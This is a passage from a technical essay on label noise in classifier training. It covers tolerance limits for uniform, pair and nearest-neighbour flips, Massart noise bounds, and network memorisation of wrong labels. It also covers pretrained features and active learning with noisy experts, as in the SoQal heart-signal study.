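In the first three rows the noise rate stays at 40%, but accuracy rises by almost eight points as the share of the most common wrong label shrinks. In the last three rows the correct label leads by about ten points, and accuracy falls by only five points as the noise rate rises from 50% to 70%. These results come from one type of network on one dataset, but they suggest that we can learn little from a noise rate without knowing which classes the labels flip to. None of the mixtures crosses the tolerance limit, and Shin and colleagues didn't test pure pair flips above 40%.

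With confusion-matrix noise at 60%, the unprotected network reached 36.3% accuracy and the best protected one 47.1%. If 60% of each class's labels had been flipped to a single other class, a learner that followed the most common label would have got almost every image wrong. The matrix therefore probably spread the flips over several classes.

### Two classes, and the 80% setting

With two classes, the nearest example from a different class always belongs to the other class, whatever the feature space. Nearest-neighbour and uniform random flips therefore both change the label to the other class with probability γ. One of the five datasets in the first version of *SoQal* has two classes, so any difference there between the two kinds of flip at the same γ would be due to chance.

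The highest noise setting in *SoQal* is 80%. By the formula, the correct label is then the most common only if no rival gets more than a quarter of the flips. With five classes there are four rivals, so the correct label can at best tie with them, which happens when the flips are uniformly random. Two of the five datasets have five classes, and on those an expert with 80% random flips gives all five answers with equal probability, whatever the trace shows. These answers contain no information, so any skill the program has must come from its initial labelled examples and the labels it assigns itself. With two classes, 80% noise reverses most labels, and swapping every answer would cut the noise rate to 20%.

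### When all the errors lie at the border

Nearest-neighbour flips leave some correct labels in every part of the feature space. At a noise rate of 10%, about nine in ten examples in each part keep their correct label, so a learner with a large enough sample can tell which label is correct. Borderline flips at the same overall rate can leave a region with no correct labels.

If examples are spread evenly along a single measurement from 0 to 100, with negatives below 50 and positives above, and the generator flips the 10% closest to the border, every label between 45 and 55 is wrong. Increasing the number of examples from 1,000 to a million raises the number of wrong labels in that strip from 100 to 100,000 without adding any correct ones. A flexible classifier will learn four zones (negative, positive, negative, positive), which match the noisy labels perfectly but give a clean error of 10%.

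Restricting the learner to a single cut-off only partly helps. The correct cut-off, 50, matches none of the flipped labels, so its noisy error is 10%. A cut-off at 45 predicts "positive" throughout the strip, so it matches the flipped labels between 45 and 50 but not those between 50 and 55, and its noisy error is 5%. The learner will therefore choose 45 or 55, which has the same noisy error, and misclassify 5% of clean examples. Under uniform random flips at the same rate, the noisy error is 10% for a cut-off at 50 and 14% for one at 45, so the learner chooses the correct cut-off.

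This sharp strip appears when the program ranks examples by their distance to a border, as in noisemodel's version with a support vector machine. If the machine misplaces the border, the strip is misplaced too. Ranking by the ratio of distances gives a more ragged result, because the distance to the nearest member of the same class depends partly on chance. An example near the border keeps its label if it has a very close neighbour of its own class, while one further away may flip because it has none. In a large sample, almost all labels right at the border are wrong, and the share of wrong labels falls with distance. Wherever that share is above one half, more data still favours the wrong class.

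### Massart noise

Learning theorists study a two-class model called Massart noise, which lets the noise rate vary but rules out such regions. Each input x has its own noise rate η(x), which the learner doesn't know, and no rate exceeds a maximum η_max below one half. Diochnos treats the model alongside uniform random flips and flips by an adversary. Uniform random flips are the special case in which every input has the same rate. A borderline model also qualifies if the chance of a flip peaks at, say, 45% on the border and declines on either side. The strip between 45 and 55 doesn't qualify, because its local rate is 100%.

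The correct rule still has the lowest noisy error. On an input where another rule is wrong, that rule disagrees with the label with probability 1 − η(x) and the correct rule with probability η(x). The difference is 1 − 2η(x), which is at least 1 − 2η_max. Averaging over all inputs gives

noisy error of a rule − noisy error of the correct rule ≥ (1 − 2η_max) × clean error of the rule.

If the correct rule is among the candidates, the previous section's bound on the number of examples therefore still holds with the peak flip rate η_max in place of η. The bound can then require many more examples, even when only a few inputs are very noisy. With a peak of 45% and an overall rate of 10%, it multiplies the sample by 100, whereas uniform random flips at 10% multiply it by only 1.6. The bound uses the peak rate because a bad rule might make all its mistakes where the labels are noisiest.

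Finding the best rule efficiently is harder, even for linear classifiers, which separate the classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. Uniform random flips shrink every average involving the labels by the same factor, 1 − 2η, so an algorithm can correct for them. Massart noise shrinks each input's contribution by a different, unknown factor. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) gave the first efficient algorithm for this noise that works for any distribution of inputs. The algorithm finds a classifier whose error on the noisy labels is at most slightly above η_max.

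This guarantee is most useful when the noise is spread evenly. If every input has the same noise rate, even a perfect classifier has a noisy error of η_max, so the algorithm comes close to the best possible result. But suppose 5% of inputs have a noise rate of 40% and the rest have none. A perfect classifier then has a noisy error of 2%, while the guarantee only limits the algorithm's noisy error to about 40%. A classifier within that limit could still misclassify more than a third of all inputs.

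There is evidence that efficient algorithms can't do much better in general. Diakonikolas and Kane (2022), in *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, studied algorithms that use the data only through estimated averages, as most standard methods do. They proved that no efficient algorithm of this kind can guarantee an error below a constant fraction of η_max, even when a perfect classifier's noisy error is far smaller. The result allows any distribution of inputs, however awkward. For inputs spread uniformly over a ball, Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues (2015) had already shown in *Efficient Learning of Linear Separators under Bounded Noise* that an efficient algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the best possible error if η_max is a small enough constant.

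Two-class nearest-neighbour flips avoid this difficulty because their noise rate is the same everywhere.

### Does the closest example show what an expert would confuse?

*SoQal* calls nearest-neighbour flips more realistic than random ones because they may represent uncertainty in doctors' diagnoses, but it doesn't test this against doctors' labels. The idea is plausible, since a doctor who misreads a trace is more likely to choose a similar condition than an unrelated one. However, the flips depend on how similarity is defined, and small changes to that definition can change the result.

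The choice of units can change which differing class is nearest. Suppose we describe each heart recording by its heart rate in beats per minute and the duration of its main spike. One recording has a rate of 70 and a spike of 0.10 seconds. A recording from class A has a rate of 72 and a spike of 0.16 seconds, and one from class B has a rate of 80 and a spike of 0.10 seconds. With durations in seconds, A is about 2 units away and B is 10, so the nearest differing class is A. With durations in milliseconds, A is about 60 units away and B is still 10, so the nearest is B. A cardiologist's diagnosis would not depend on the units. Rescaling both features to the same spread removes the dependence on units, but it also gives the features equal weight, which may not match how an expert weighs them.

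A compressed space involves similar choices, but they are less visible. The P wave, a small bump before the main spike of a heartbeat, is absent in atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder. Cardiologists look for the bump, but it is so small that it adds little to the distance between two traces. A compression that keeps only the largest variations may discard it. The generator could then treat traces with and without the bump as near neighbours, even though a cardiologist would easily tell them apart. A trained network might retain the bump but also place recordings close together because they came from the same machine. The confusion matrix that Shin and colleagues used has the same weakness, since it records which classes a network confuses.

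The rival also depends on how many examples of each class the dataset contains. If two conditions resemble a third equally closely, but the dataset has 900 recordings of one and 100 of the other, the closest recording will come from the larger class about 90% of the time. By the formula above, the tolerance limit is then 52.6%, compared with 66.7% if the two classes were the same size. Doctors may also lean towards common conditions when in doubt, so some bias like this could be realistic. However, it should reflect how common the conditions are in the clinic, and many datasets contain extra examples of rare conditions so that programs can learn them.

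A single outlier can have an even larger effect. Suppose one unusual fox lies in the middle of a cluster of 1,000 cats, with the dogs just outside. That fox is the closest example from another class for most of the cats, so at 60% noise the generator may relabel several hundred of them as foxes, although foxes in general look nothing like them. The outlier may itself be a labelling mistake in the original dataset, such as a cat labelled "fox", in which case one human error leads to hundreds of simulated ones.

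Outliers distort borderline flips in a different way. A recording 10 units from both the nearest member of its own class and the nearest member of another class has a ratio of 1. A recording close to the border, 0.5 units from its own class and 1 unit from another, has a ratio of 0.5, so the program would flip the isolated recording first. An expert might well be unsure about the isolated recording too, but from lack of experience with such cases rather than from confusion between two similar classes.

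Taking a vote among several neighbours reduces the influence of a single outlier. The routine in noisemodel's *Mislabeling based on k-nearest neighbors* (2022) chooses the most common class among the k closest examples with a different label. With k = 5, four dogs would outvote one outlying fox. The package's borderline generators use k = 1 by default. With a larger k, a rare class can lose the vote even when its examples are the closest.

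## How neural networks train on flipped labels

The sample bounds in the previous sections apply to a learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements. Training a neural network instead adjusts its thousands or millions of weights in small steps, each of which lowers a penalty on a batch of examples. The usual penalty, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the observed label. A network can lower this penalty by learning what cats have in common, or by memorising that one photograph of a cat has the label "dog". Its tolerance of flipped labels depends largely on how much it memorises.

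### From shared patterns to individual errors

Suppose a dataset has ten classes and 40% of its labels are flipped uniformly at random to other classes. Of 1,000 cat photographs, 600 keep the label "cat" and about 44 get each of the nine wrong labels. A network that can't yet tell the cat photographs apart does best by giving each one a 60% probability of "cat" and 4.4% for each other class. Its average cross-entropy loss is then about 1.55, and its top choice is correct for every photograph. To lower the loss further, it has to memorize the labels of individual photographs. If it does this for all 1,000, the loss drops almost to zero, although the network has learned nothing more about cats.

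Networks tend to learn the pattern shared by correctly labelled examples before they memorise the wrong labels. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, cite earlier work that observed this order and note that many training methods for noisy labels rely on it. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, suggest a reason. Each training step averages the weight changes computed from the examples in a batch. Correct labels push the weights in similar directions, while random wrong labels push them in many directions and roughly cancel out. Once the network is confident about the correctly labelled examples, most of the remaining penalty comes from the mislabelled ones, so further training increasingly consists of memorising them.

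Neural networks have more than enough capacity to fit flipped labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a random one. An Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.8% on the test photographs, which is no better than guessing. Training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a larger version matched 95% of a million random labels. The paper also proves that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n examples, each described by d numbers. That is about 103,000 weights for the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, and the Inception network had 1.6 million.

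With the true labels, the same network classified about 86% of test photographs correctly, even without any of the usual measures against memorisation. This is puzzling because, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) notes, classical theory predicts good performance on new data when the family of candidate rules is simple, and a family that can fit random labels is not. The usual measures did not reliably prevent memorisation. When Zhang and colleagues added weight decay, a penalty on large weights, Inception still fitted the random labels, although another network, AlexNet, no longer did.

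### Measured tolerance depends on when training stops

Zhang and colleagues also corrupted only some of the labels, replacing each label with probability p by one drawn at random from all ten classes. The networks fitted the training labels perfectly at every p, but their test error after full training rose steadily towards 90% as p increased. Judging by this rise, networks tolerate almost no noise.

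Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018), in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, stopped training early and found much higher tolerance. They expected networks to memorise wrong labels if trained for longer, so they set aside a tenth of the examples in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to decide when to stop. Accuracy under uniform noise then fell noticeably only as the noise setting approached 90%. They use the redraw convention, so a setting of 90% means 81% of labels are wrong.

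Two results for MNIST with uniform flips at 50% differ even more. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, trained a small network with two convolutional layers (layers that detect the same local patterns across the whole image) for ten passes through the data and reached 98.0% accuracy. In *Co-teaching* (2018), which proposes a method for training on noisy labels, a baseline network with nine convolutional layers and no protection against noise reached only 66.1%. The networks and training settings differ in several ways, but a drop in accuracy this large is hard to explain without memorisation, because the correct label was nine times as common as any wrong one.

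When early stopping relies on held-out examples whose labels are also noisy, a fall in clean accuracy looks smaller than it is. With ten classes and uniform flips at 40%, a fall from 90% to 80% appears as a fall from 54% to 49%, which is easy to detect with a few thousand held-out examples. Pair flips are less safe because a worse classifier can score higher on the noisy labels, which could lead to stopping at the wrong point.

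### A hundred random labels for each clean one

In most experiments, raising the noise rate also reduces the number of correct labels. Rolnick and colleagues separated the two effects by keeping one correctly labelled copy of each training image and adding up to 100 copies with labels drawn at random from all classes. On MNIST, a tenth of the random labels are correct by chance, so with 100 added copies, 11 of every 101 labels are correct. This gives a noise rate of about 89%, just under the 90% limit for uniform random flips. A four-layer convolutional network still reached 91% accuracy, while a perceptron, which has a single layer of weights, reached 40%.

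| Dataset | Random labels per clean label | Noise rate | Tolerance limit | Best network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 89% | 90% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 82% | 90% | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 83% | 99.9% | 70% (true class among the top five guesses) |

These noise rates are similar, but the tasks differ in difficulty. On MNIST, each digit's correct label appears on 10.9% of its copies and each wrong label on 9.9%. On ImageNet, the correct label is about 200 times as common as any wrong one, because the random labels are spread over 1,000 classes.

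The MNIST result also depended on a very large training set. With 100 random labels for each clean one, 60,000 digits become about six million examples. When Rolnick and colleagues varied the number of digits, they found a threshold below which training failed and above which more data added little. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when each came with 10 random ones (22,000 examples in total), and about 10,000 when each came with 50 (510,000 in total).

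These figures agree well with the theory for uniform random flips, in which the number of examples needed grows as 1/(1 − p)², where p is the share of purely random labels. Here 1 − p is 1/11 and 1/51 for the two noisy datasets, so they should be worth about 180 and 200 clean examples. The closeness of these two numbers suggests that the theory gives roughly the right scaling for a network too, although it was derived for a different kind of learner. Over the full range of noise levels, the number of clean labels needed grew slightly faster than linearly with the noise ratio.

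Batch size matters because the effects of random labels cancel out only on average. With 100 random labels per clean one, a batch of 128 examples contains between one and two guaranteed clean labels. Doubling the batch doubles the clean labels' combined push on the weights, while the part of the random labels' push that doesn't cancel out grows only by a factor of about 1.4. In tests on MNIST with batches of 32 to 256, larger batches improved accuracy under noise. When Rolnick and colleagues simulated an infinitely large batch by replacing the random labels with their average effect, accuracy no longer fell as the noise increased.

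Taking smaller steps has a similar effect, since the errors in successive batches then average out. The best step size fell as the noise rose, and Rolnick and colleagues chose it separately for each noise level. That choice would be difficult with only noisy labels, because at the highest noise setting on MNIST, a difference of ten percentage points in clean accuracy becomes only 0.1 points when measured on noisy labels. Their results therefore show what a well-tuned network can do, and a project without a clean test set may do worse.

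Rolnick and colleagues also tested whether the pattern of wrong labels mattered. They trained on MNIST with 20 noisy labels per clean one and gradually made some wrong labels more common than others, until the most common was as frequent as the correct one. They favoured the labels the network most often confused with the correct digit in one version, the least confusable labels in another, and labels in random order in a third. In all three, accuracy stayed close to that for uniform noise until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the correct one. Favouring confusable labels did slightly less harm than favouring random ones.

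This noise was far less concentrated than pair flips. With 20 random labels per clean one, about 14% of labels are correct. If that share stays fixed, the most common wrong label can also make up at most 14% of labels, or a sixth of the wrong ones. Under pair flips, all the wrong labels for a class are the same. The choice of wrong label also depended only on the digit's class, so every handwritten 7 had the same chance of being labelled 1, however much it looked like one.

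### Flips that share a location

Another test by Rolnick and colleagues suggests that wrong labels may do the most harm on images that resemble those the network has to classify. They added randomly labelled images from three sources to CIFAR-10. Photographs from CIFAR-100, which has different classes, did about half as much damage as photographs from CIFAR-10 itself, and images of pure static did almost none.

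Drory and colleagues tested whether the location of label errors matters by concentrating them. They trained a network on clean labels and used its last internal layer as a feature space. They then divided each class into clusters of similar images, picked one cluster and gave every image in it the same wrong label. They give the example of an annotator who labels every poodle as a cat. On MNIST, accuracy stayed close to 100% when noise at a 20% setting was spread randomly, but fell to about 80% when the same share of wrong labels was concentrated in clusters.

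The drop to 80% occurs because the errors are clustered. If a fifth of the images lie in mislabelled clusters, about a fifth of test images will resemble them, and the network will get nearly all of those wrong. Stopping training early doesn't help, because the wrong label is the shared pattern within a cluster. Collecting more images with the same errors doesn't help either.

Drory and colleagues explain both results by comparing the network to a nearest-neighbour vote. They found that the probabilities it assigns to the classes of a test image roughly match the mix of labels on similar training images. For instance, redrawing 30% of CIFAR-10 labels at random leaves 73% of each class's labels correct and gives each wrong label a 3% share, and the network's probabilities are close to these. Its top choice is therefore right as long as the correct label is the most common one among similar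 training images. Consistent with this, networks tolerated pair flips up to a noise rate of nearly 50%.

In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) compared five kinds of label noise that depend on an example's position. They trained a small network on artificial two-dimensional data with overlapping classes and 100 training examples per class. The most harmful noise mostly flipped examples far from any class boundary, giving each the label of its most likely wrong class. It reduced accuracy significantly at noise rates of only 10% and 20%. Noise that picked examples at random but assigned the most likely wrong label did no more harm than noise based on class alone.

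Flips deep inside a class do the most harm because wrong predictions there reduce accuracy more. Near a boundary between overlapping classes, an input might belong to its most likely class only 55% of the time and to the runner-up 45% of the time. If flips lead the network to predict the runner-up, accuracy on such inputs falls by ten points. Deep inside a class, where the most likely class is correct 99% of the time, the same mistake lowers it by 98 points. Oyen and colleagues expect real errors to occur mostly where the features are ambiguous, so the most damaging pattern in their study is not the one they expect from annotators. They also report that the difference between position-based and class-based noise appeared to shrink as the number of classes grew.

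Their experiments with photographs came closer to nearest-neighbour flips. They reduced each CIFAR-10 photograph to a hash, a code that is similar for similar-looking pictures, and averaged the hashes of each class to find its centre. In one condition, a class's labels could flip only to the classes with the nearest centres. In the other, each photograph's wrong label depended on the distances from its own hash to the class centres. The table gives the accuracy of CleanLab, a method that removes suspected errors before training, so a network trained without this step would probably do worse.

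| Wrong classes available | Tolerance limit for class-based flips | 40% noise, by class | 40% noise, by photograph | 60% noise, by class | 60% noise, by photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 83.4% | 82.5% | 21.7% | 32.1% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 86.3% | 84.3% | 73.1% | 56.9% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 86.7% | 86.0% | 81.7% | 76.0% |

At 40% noise, every condition is below its limit and accuracy hardly varies. At 60%, accuracy collapses when all the flips in a class go to one other class. It falls less when the single wrong label depends on the photograph, probably because different cats have different nearest classes, which spreads out the wrong labels. With two possible wrong classes, accuracy instead falls more when the flips depend on the photograph. A photograph much closer to one of the two centres may get most of its wrong labels from that class, so the correct label can be outnumbered locally,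 as it was for the cats near the dogs in the previous section.

### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Rolnick and colleagues concluded that networks can tolerate an almost arbitrary amount of noise, while Oyen and colleagues concluded that accuracy can fall sharply at low noise rates. Results on MNIST show how both can be true. The table gives label shares for images of one class or for images within the mislabelled cluster.

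| Experiment | Noise rate | Correct label | Commonest wrong label | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drory and colleagues, randomly spread | 18% | 82% | 2% | about 100% |
| Drory and colleagues, clustered | 20% | 0% | 100% | about 80% |
| *Co-teaching* baseline, pair flips | 45% | 55% | 45% | 56.5% |
| *Co-teaching* baseline, uniform flips | 50% | 50% | 5.6% | 66.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues, uniform flips | 50% | 50% | 5.6% | 98.0% |
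| Rolnick and colleagues, uniform labels added | 89% | 10.9% | 9.9% | 91% |

The clustered errors cause failures because the wrong label is the most common one among similar images. Oyen and colleagues created this situation by concentrating flips within a class. Rolnick and colleagues did not, because their noise did not depend on the individual image and kept the correct label at least as common as any other.

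Memorising wrong labels is a separate cause of failure that can't be seen from the label shares. The *Co-teaching* baseline did worse at 50% uniform noise than Rolnick and colleagues' network did at 89%, even though its correct labels had a far larger lead. The baseline had only about 30,000 wrong labels to memorise, while Rolnick and colleagues' network, trained on six million examples, had more than five million. Step size may also have played a part, since Rolnick and colleagues tuned it for each noise level.

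Another possible explanation is that Rolnick and colleagues reused the same images with contradictory labels, which no network can fit exactly. They checked this by training with 2,500 clean digits and adding noisy labels either to the same digits or to new ones, and found essentially no difference. However, MNIST has only 57,500 other training digits, enough for 23 new ones per clean label, so the check can't rule out this explanation at 100 noisy labels per clean label.

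The pair-flip baseline suffered from both problems. At 45% noise, the correct label was only ten percentage points more common than the wrong one, so the shared pattern was weak. A classifier that copied the label of a similar training image would be right 55% of the time, and the network did barely better, at 56.5%. With uniform flips, the network was almost ten points more accurate, even at a higher noise rate of 50%.

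Test accuracy can also understate what a network has learned. Li and colleagues measure robustness by training a network on noisy labels, then using a small clean dataset to fit a linear model to the network's internal features. In one of their tests, a network had to predict a number from a graph, and every training label was wrong by a random amount that averaged 10. Its predictions were far off, but its features still varied in line with the true values. A few clean labels could therefore be enough to get useful predictions from a network that does badly on the test set. They found that this method worked best when the structure of the network suited the task.

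### When a learner can ignore the noise

The comparisons above rest on whether the correct label is the commonest among similar inputs. Zhu and colleagues turn this idea into an exact quantity for each input, the relative signal strength. At an input x, let c_j be the probability that its true class is j, and n_j the probability that its observed label is j. The formula compares the lead of the most probable class over each alternative j in the noisy labels with the same lead in the clean ones:

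relative signal strength at x = the smallest value, over all j, of (max n − n_j) / (max c − c_j).

Suppose the true class is certainly "dog", and the noisy labels are "dog" 60% of the time, "cat" 30% and "fox" 10%. The noise shrinks the lead of "dog" over "cat" from 1 to 0.3, and its lead over "fox" from 1 to 0.5. The relative signal strength is the smaller of the two ratios, 0.3. An alternative doesn't count if the lead over it is zero both before and after the noise. If the most probable noisy label is wrong, the relative signal strength is zero, however small that label's lead over the correct one.

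If the classes don't overlap and the correct label is the most common, the strength is the correct label's frequency minus that of the most common wrong label. For ten classes at 40% noise, this gives the earlier gaps of 0.56 for uniform flips and 0.2 for pair flips. The strength is zero in the region of a mislabelled cluster. The measure therefore combines the noise rate, the choice of wrong label and the location of the errors in one number per input.

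Zhu and colleagues use it to bound the error of a learner that ignores the noise and picks the rule with the fewest disagreements. Suppose that a share s of inputs has a strength of κ or less, that the learner sees m examples, and that V is the Natarajan dimension of its rules, which extends the VC dimension to several classes. If the rules include the best classifier for the noisy labels, then up to constants and logarithms,

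expected clean error − lowest possible clean error ≤ s + (1/κ) × √(V/m).

More data shrinks the second term. Halving κ requires four times as many examples, as with the gaps in the earlier sample bounds. The term s remains however many examples there are, because the labels on those inputs may be misleading.

They also prove that no method using only the noisy labels can guarantee much better results across all problems with the same s and κ. At best, such a method can reduce s to (1 − 1/K)s, where K is the number of classes. Ignoring the noise is therefore close to optimal in the worst case. Outside knowledge, such as knowing that most labels in a two-class dataset are reversed, can change this.

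If the classes don't overlap, label noise preserves the best prediction as long as the correct label is more probable than each wrong one for every input and every true class. This condition may not be enough when classes overlap, as with the annotators described earlier who miss 40% of positive cases but never mislabel a negative one. Zhu and colleagues prove that, among noise described by a transition matrix at each input, only uniform random flips below the limit preserve the best prediction for every possible overlap.

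The bound doesn't cover a large network that has trained long enough to memorise its labels. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that specialised methods often outperform ordinary training from scratch. They therefore propose ignoring the noise only after freezing the features.

### Pretrained features and fine-tuning

In their main experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 photographs with noisy labels, using features from DINOv2, a network pretrained on images without labels. They kept DINOv2's weights fixed, so the wrong labels could not damage the features, and a linear classifier has little capacity to memorise individual photographs. Cross-validation on the noisy labels was enough to choose the classifier's settings.

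| Uniform noise rate | Linear classifier on raw pixels | Linear classifier on DINOv2 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41.4% | 99.3% |
| 50% | 39.4% | 99.1% |
| 70% | 35.2% | 98.8% |
| 80% | 26.7% | 95.5% |
| 85% | 18.0% | 76.9% |
| 90% | 10.3% | 10.1% |

The classifier trained on pretrained features lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy at 70% noise, then dropped to chance at the theoretical limit. The classifier trained on raw pixels was also fairly robust, but its accuracy was low to begin with. Good features explain the high initial accuracy, and the classifier's simplicity explains much of the resistance to noise. The result may not carry over to tasks where pretrained features separate the classes poorly, such as distinguishing two similar heart rhythms.

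Flips that depended on the photograph lowered accuracy far more. Zhu and colleagues used a published generator for such noise and measured 98.2% accuracy at a noise rate of 30%, 93.4% at 40% and 74.7% at 50%. Uniform flips at 50% had barely lowered accuracy. Even excellent features can't help much when the most common label for a given kind of photograph is wrong.

Fine-tuning continues to train the pretrained network's own weights, which brings back the risk of memorisation. Zhu and colleagues tested fine-tuning with labels from crowd workers, about 40% of which were wrong in the noisiest set. With clean labels, fine-tuning a small version of DINOv2 raised accuracy from 96.1% to 98.2%. With the noisiest labels, the fine-tuned network's accuracy fell to 67.4%, while the linear classifier on unchanged features reached 91.1%. Two other pretrained networks showed the same reversal.

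Milder noise made the choice less clear. On a cleaner set of crowd labels, fine-tuning still raised the accuracy of one of the three networks from 89.2% to 92.0%, but it lowered the accuracy of the other two. These tests covered only images and human errors, so they don't show how much accuracy fine-tuning would lose under uniform or nearest-neighbour flips, or in a language model.

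## Learning by asking a noisy expert

The crowd workers in the last section labelled a fixed collection of photographs before training began. In active learning, the program chooses which examples a person should label and trains between requests. Researchers call the source of the labels an oracle, which is usually a human expert or a simulation of one. The aim is to reach a given accuracy with fewer labels, which matters when each one takes a cardiologist's time. The usual procedure is a loop:

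1. Train a classifier on a small labelled set.
2. Score every example in a large unlabelled pool by how much its label would help.
3. Send the highest-scoring examples to the oracle.
4. Add the answers to the labelled set and return to step 1.

A common score is BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement). The program makes several variants of the network by randomly switching off some of its connections, then measures how much their predictions differ. Suppose there are two classes, and one variant gives the first class a probability of 90% while another gives it 10%. Their average is 50%, which has an entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of 1 bit, while each prediction alone has 0.47 bits. The score is the difference, 0.53 bits. If both variants give 50%, the score is zero. BALD therefore favours examples that more training could settle over those for which every variant gives the classes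 similar probabilities. An expert may find the latter hard too, so favouring the former could reduce the number of wrong answers.

### What one wrong answer costs

A simple case shows why wrong labels can do more damage here than in a fixed dataset. The examples are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 100, with negatives below an unknown cut-off and positives above it. A learner that can choose its questions asks about 50 first. If the answer is "positive", the cut-off lies below 50 and the next question is about 25. Ten correct answers narrow the cut-off to one of 1,024 equal intervals. A learner that receives random examples needs on the order of a thousand labels for the same precision.

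If the expert is wrong 10% of the time, all ten answers are correct in only 35% of searches. A wrong first answer discards the half that contains the cut-off. Correct answers after that move the learner back towards 50, so it misclassifies everything between 50 and the true cut-off, which is 25% of inputs on average. A mistake in the tenth answer misclassifies only about 0.05% of inputs. One wrong label would hardly affect a learner trained on a thousand randomly chosen examples.

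The learner can avoid this by never discarding a candidate completely. It gives every possible cut-off a weight, multiplies the weight by 1 − η if the cut-off agrees with the answer and by η if it doesn't, and asks its next question at the point that splits the total weight in half. Each answer then supplies on average

1 + η log₂ η + (1 − η) log₂(1 − η) bits,

and finding one interval among 1,024 takes ten bits.

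| Noise rate η | Bits per answer | Approximate number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 19 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 84 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 344 |

At 40% noise, an active learner needs about 34 times as many questions as it would without noise, which is not much more than the factor of 25 for a learner with random examples. Because the active learner starts from ten questions and the other from a thousand examples, active learning keeps its advantage under uniform random flips, provided that the learner allows for the flips and the errors in the answers are independent.

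### Asking where the expert is least reliable

The questions in this search cluster around the cut-off. If the expert's errors do too, the noise rate among the answers can be far higher than in the whole pool. Suppose the cut-off is 52 and the expert mislabels the closest 10% of examples, those between 47 and 57. An ordinary search with no weights asks about 50 and gets a wrong answer. The next four answers are correct and bring it to just below 47. It then moves back and forth across the edge of the mislabelled strip. Five of its first ten answers are wrong, although only 10% of the pool is mislabelled. The search settles at 47 and misclassifies 5% of inputs, as the cut-off learner did in the earlier example with borderline flips. Adding weights doesn't help, because they are based on the assumption that the correct answer is more probable everywhere.

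Errors that become gradually more common near the cut-off do less harm. If position is measured from 0 to 1 instead, and the expert is right with probability ½ + d at a distance d from the cut-off, the correct answer is more likely than the wrong one by 2d. The learner then needs roughly 1/(2d)² answers to tell which side of the cut-off a point is on. An active learner can ask all its m questions near the cut-off and locate it to within about 1/(2√m), which is 0.005 for 10,000 questions. A learner with 10,000 random examples has only a share d of them at the relevant distance, and solving m × d × (2d)² = 1 gives a precision of about 0.03.

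Asking still helps, but with an error-free expert the active learner would have needed only seven questions to reach 0.005. To become ten times more precise, it needs 100 times as many answers from a noisy expert, compared with three or four extra answers from one who makes no mistakes.

### How SoQal decides whether to ask

*SoQal*, by Kiyasseh, Zhu and Clifton, adds a decision between the second and third steps of the loop. Once the program has picked an example, it either asks a physician for the label or uses its own prediction, called a pseudo-label. The first version of the study used five sets of heart signals, a later one under the name SoCal added the CIFAR-10 photographs, and the version published in 2022 kept four heart datasets. The results for noisy experts cover only heart signals.

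| Dataset | Classes | Labelled at the start | Unlabelled pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. PhysioNet 2015, pulse signal | 5 | 401 traces, 18 patients | 4,233 traces, 171 patients |
| 2. PhysioNet 2015, electrocardiogram | 5 | 401 traces, 18 patients | 4,233 traces, 171 patients |
| 3. PhysioNet 2017, electrocardiogram | 4 | 1,776 traces, 545 patients | 16,479 traces, 4,914 patients |
| 4. Cardiology, electrocardiogram | 12 | 452 traces, 20 patients | 4,110 traces, 181 patients |

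A small convolutional network turns each trace into a list of features. One output layer predicts the type of heart rhythm. A second output, the selection network, produces a number r between 0 and 1 that should be high when the predicted rhythm is wrong. The program uses labelled traces to train r towards 1 for each misclassified trace and towards 0 for each correct one. Mistakes are common early in training and rare later, so the program weights each mistake by the ratio of correct to incorrect predictions in the batch. If 64 of 256 predictions are wrong, each mistake counts three times, which gives the two groups equal influence.

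After each pass through the data, the program fits one bell curve to the r values of correctly classified traces and another to those of misclassified ones. It uses the Hellinger distance to measure how well the curves separate, with 0 for identical curves and 1 for curves that don't overlap. If the distance is below 0.15, the program always asks the physician. Above that, it asks only if a new trace's r is more probable under the curve for misclassified traces. Every five passes, the program selects 2% of the remaining pool and applies this rule to each selected trace.

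The threshold is low. For two bell curves of equal width, a Hellinger distance of 0.15 puts their centres only about 0.43 standard deviations apart, so the rule makes the wrong choice about 42% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Suppose the network classifies 900 of 1,000 traces correctly. At the threshold, the program would ask unnecessarily about roughly 374 of those 900, catch 58 of the 100 mistakes, and add the other 42 to the training set as pseudo-labels. The choices improve as training continues because the curves move further apart.

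A noisy expert also interferes with this mechanism, as *SoQal* acknowledges. Once the labelled set contains flipped labels, a correct prediction can count as a mistake. With five classes, 20% uniform random flips and a classifier that is right 80% of the time, about 35 of every 100 predictions would disagree with their labels, and in 16 of those cases the classifier would be right and the expert wrong. The selection network would learn to request expert labels for traces that the classifier already gets right.

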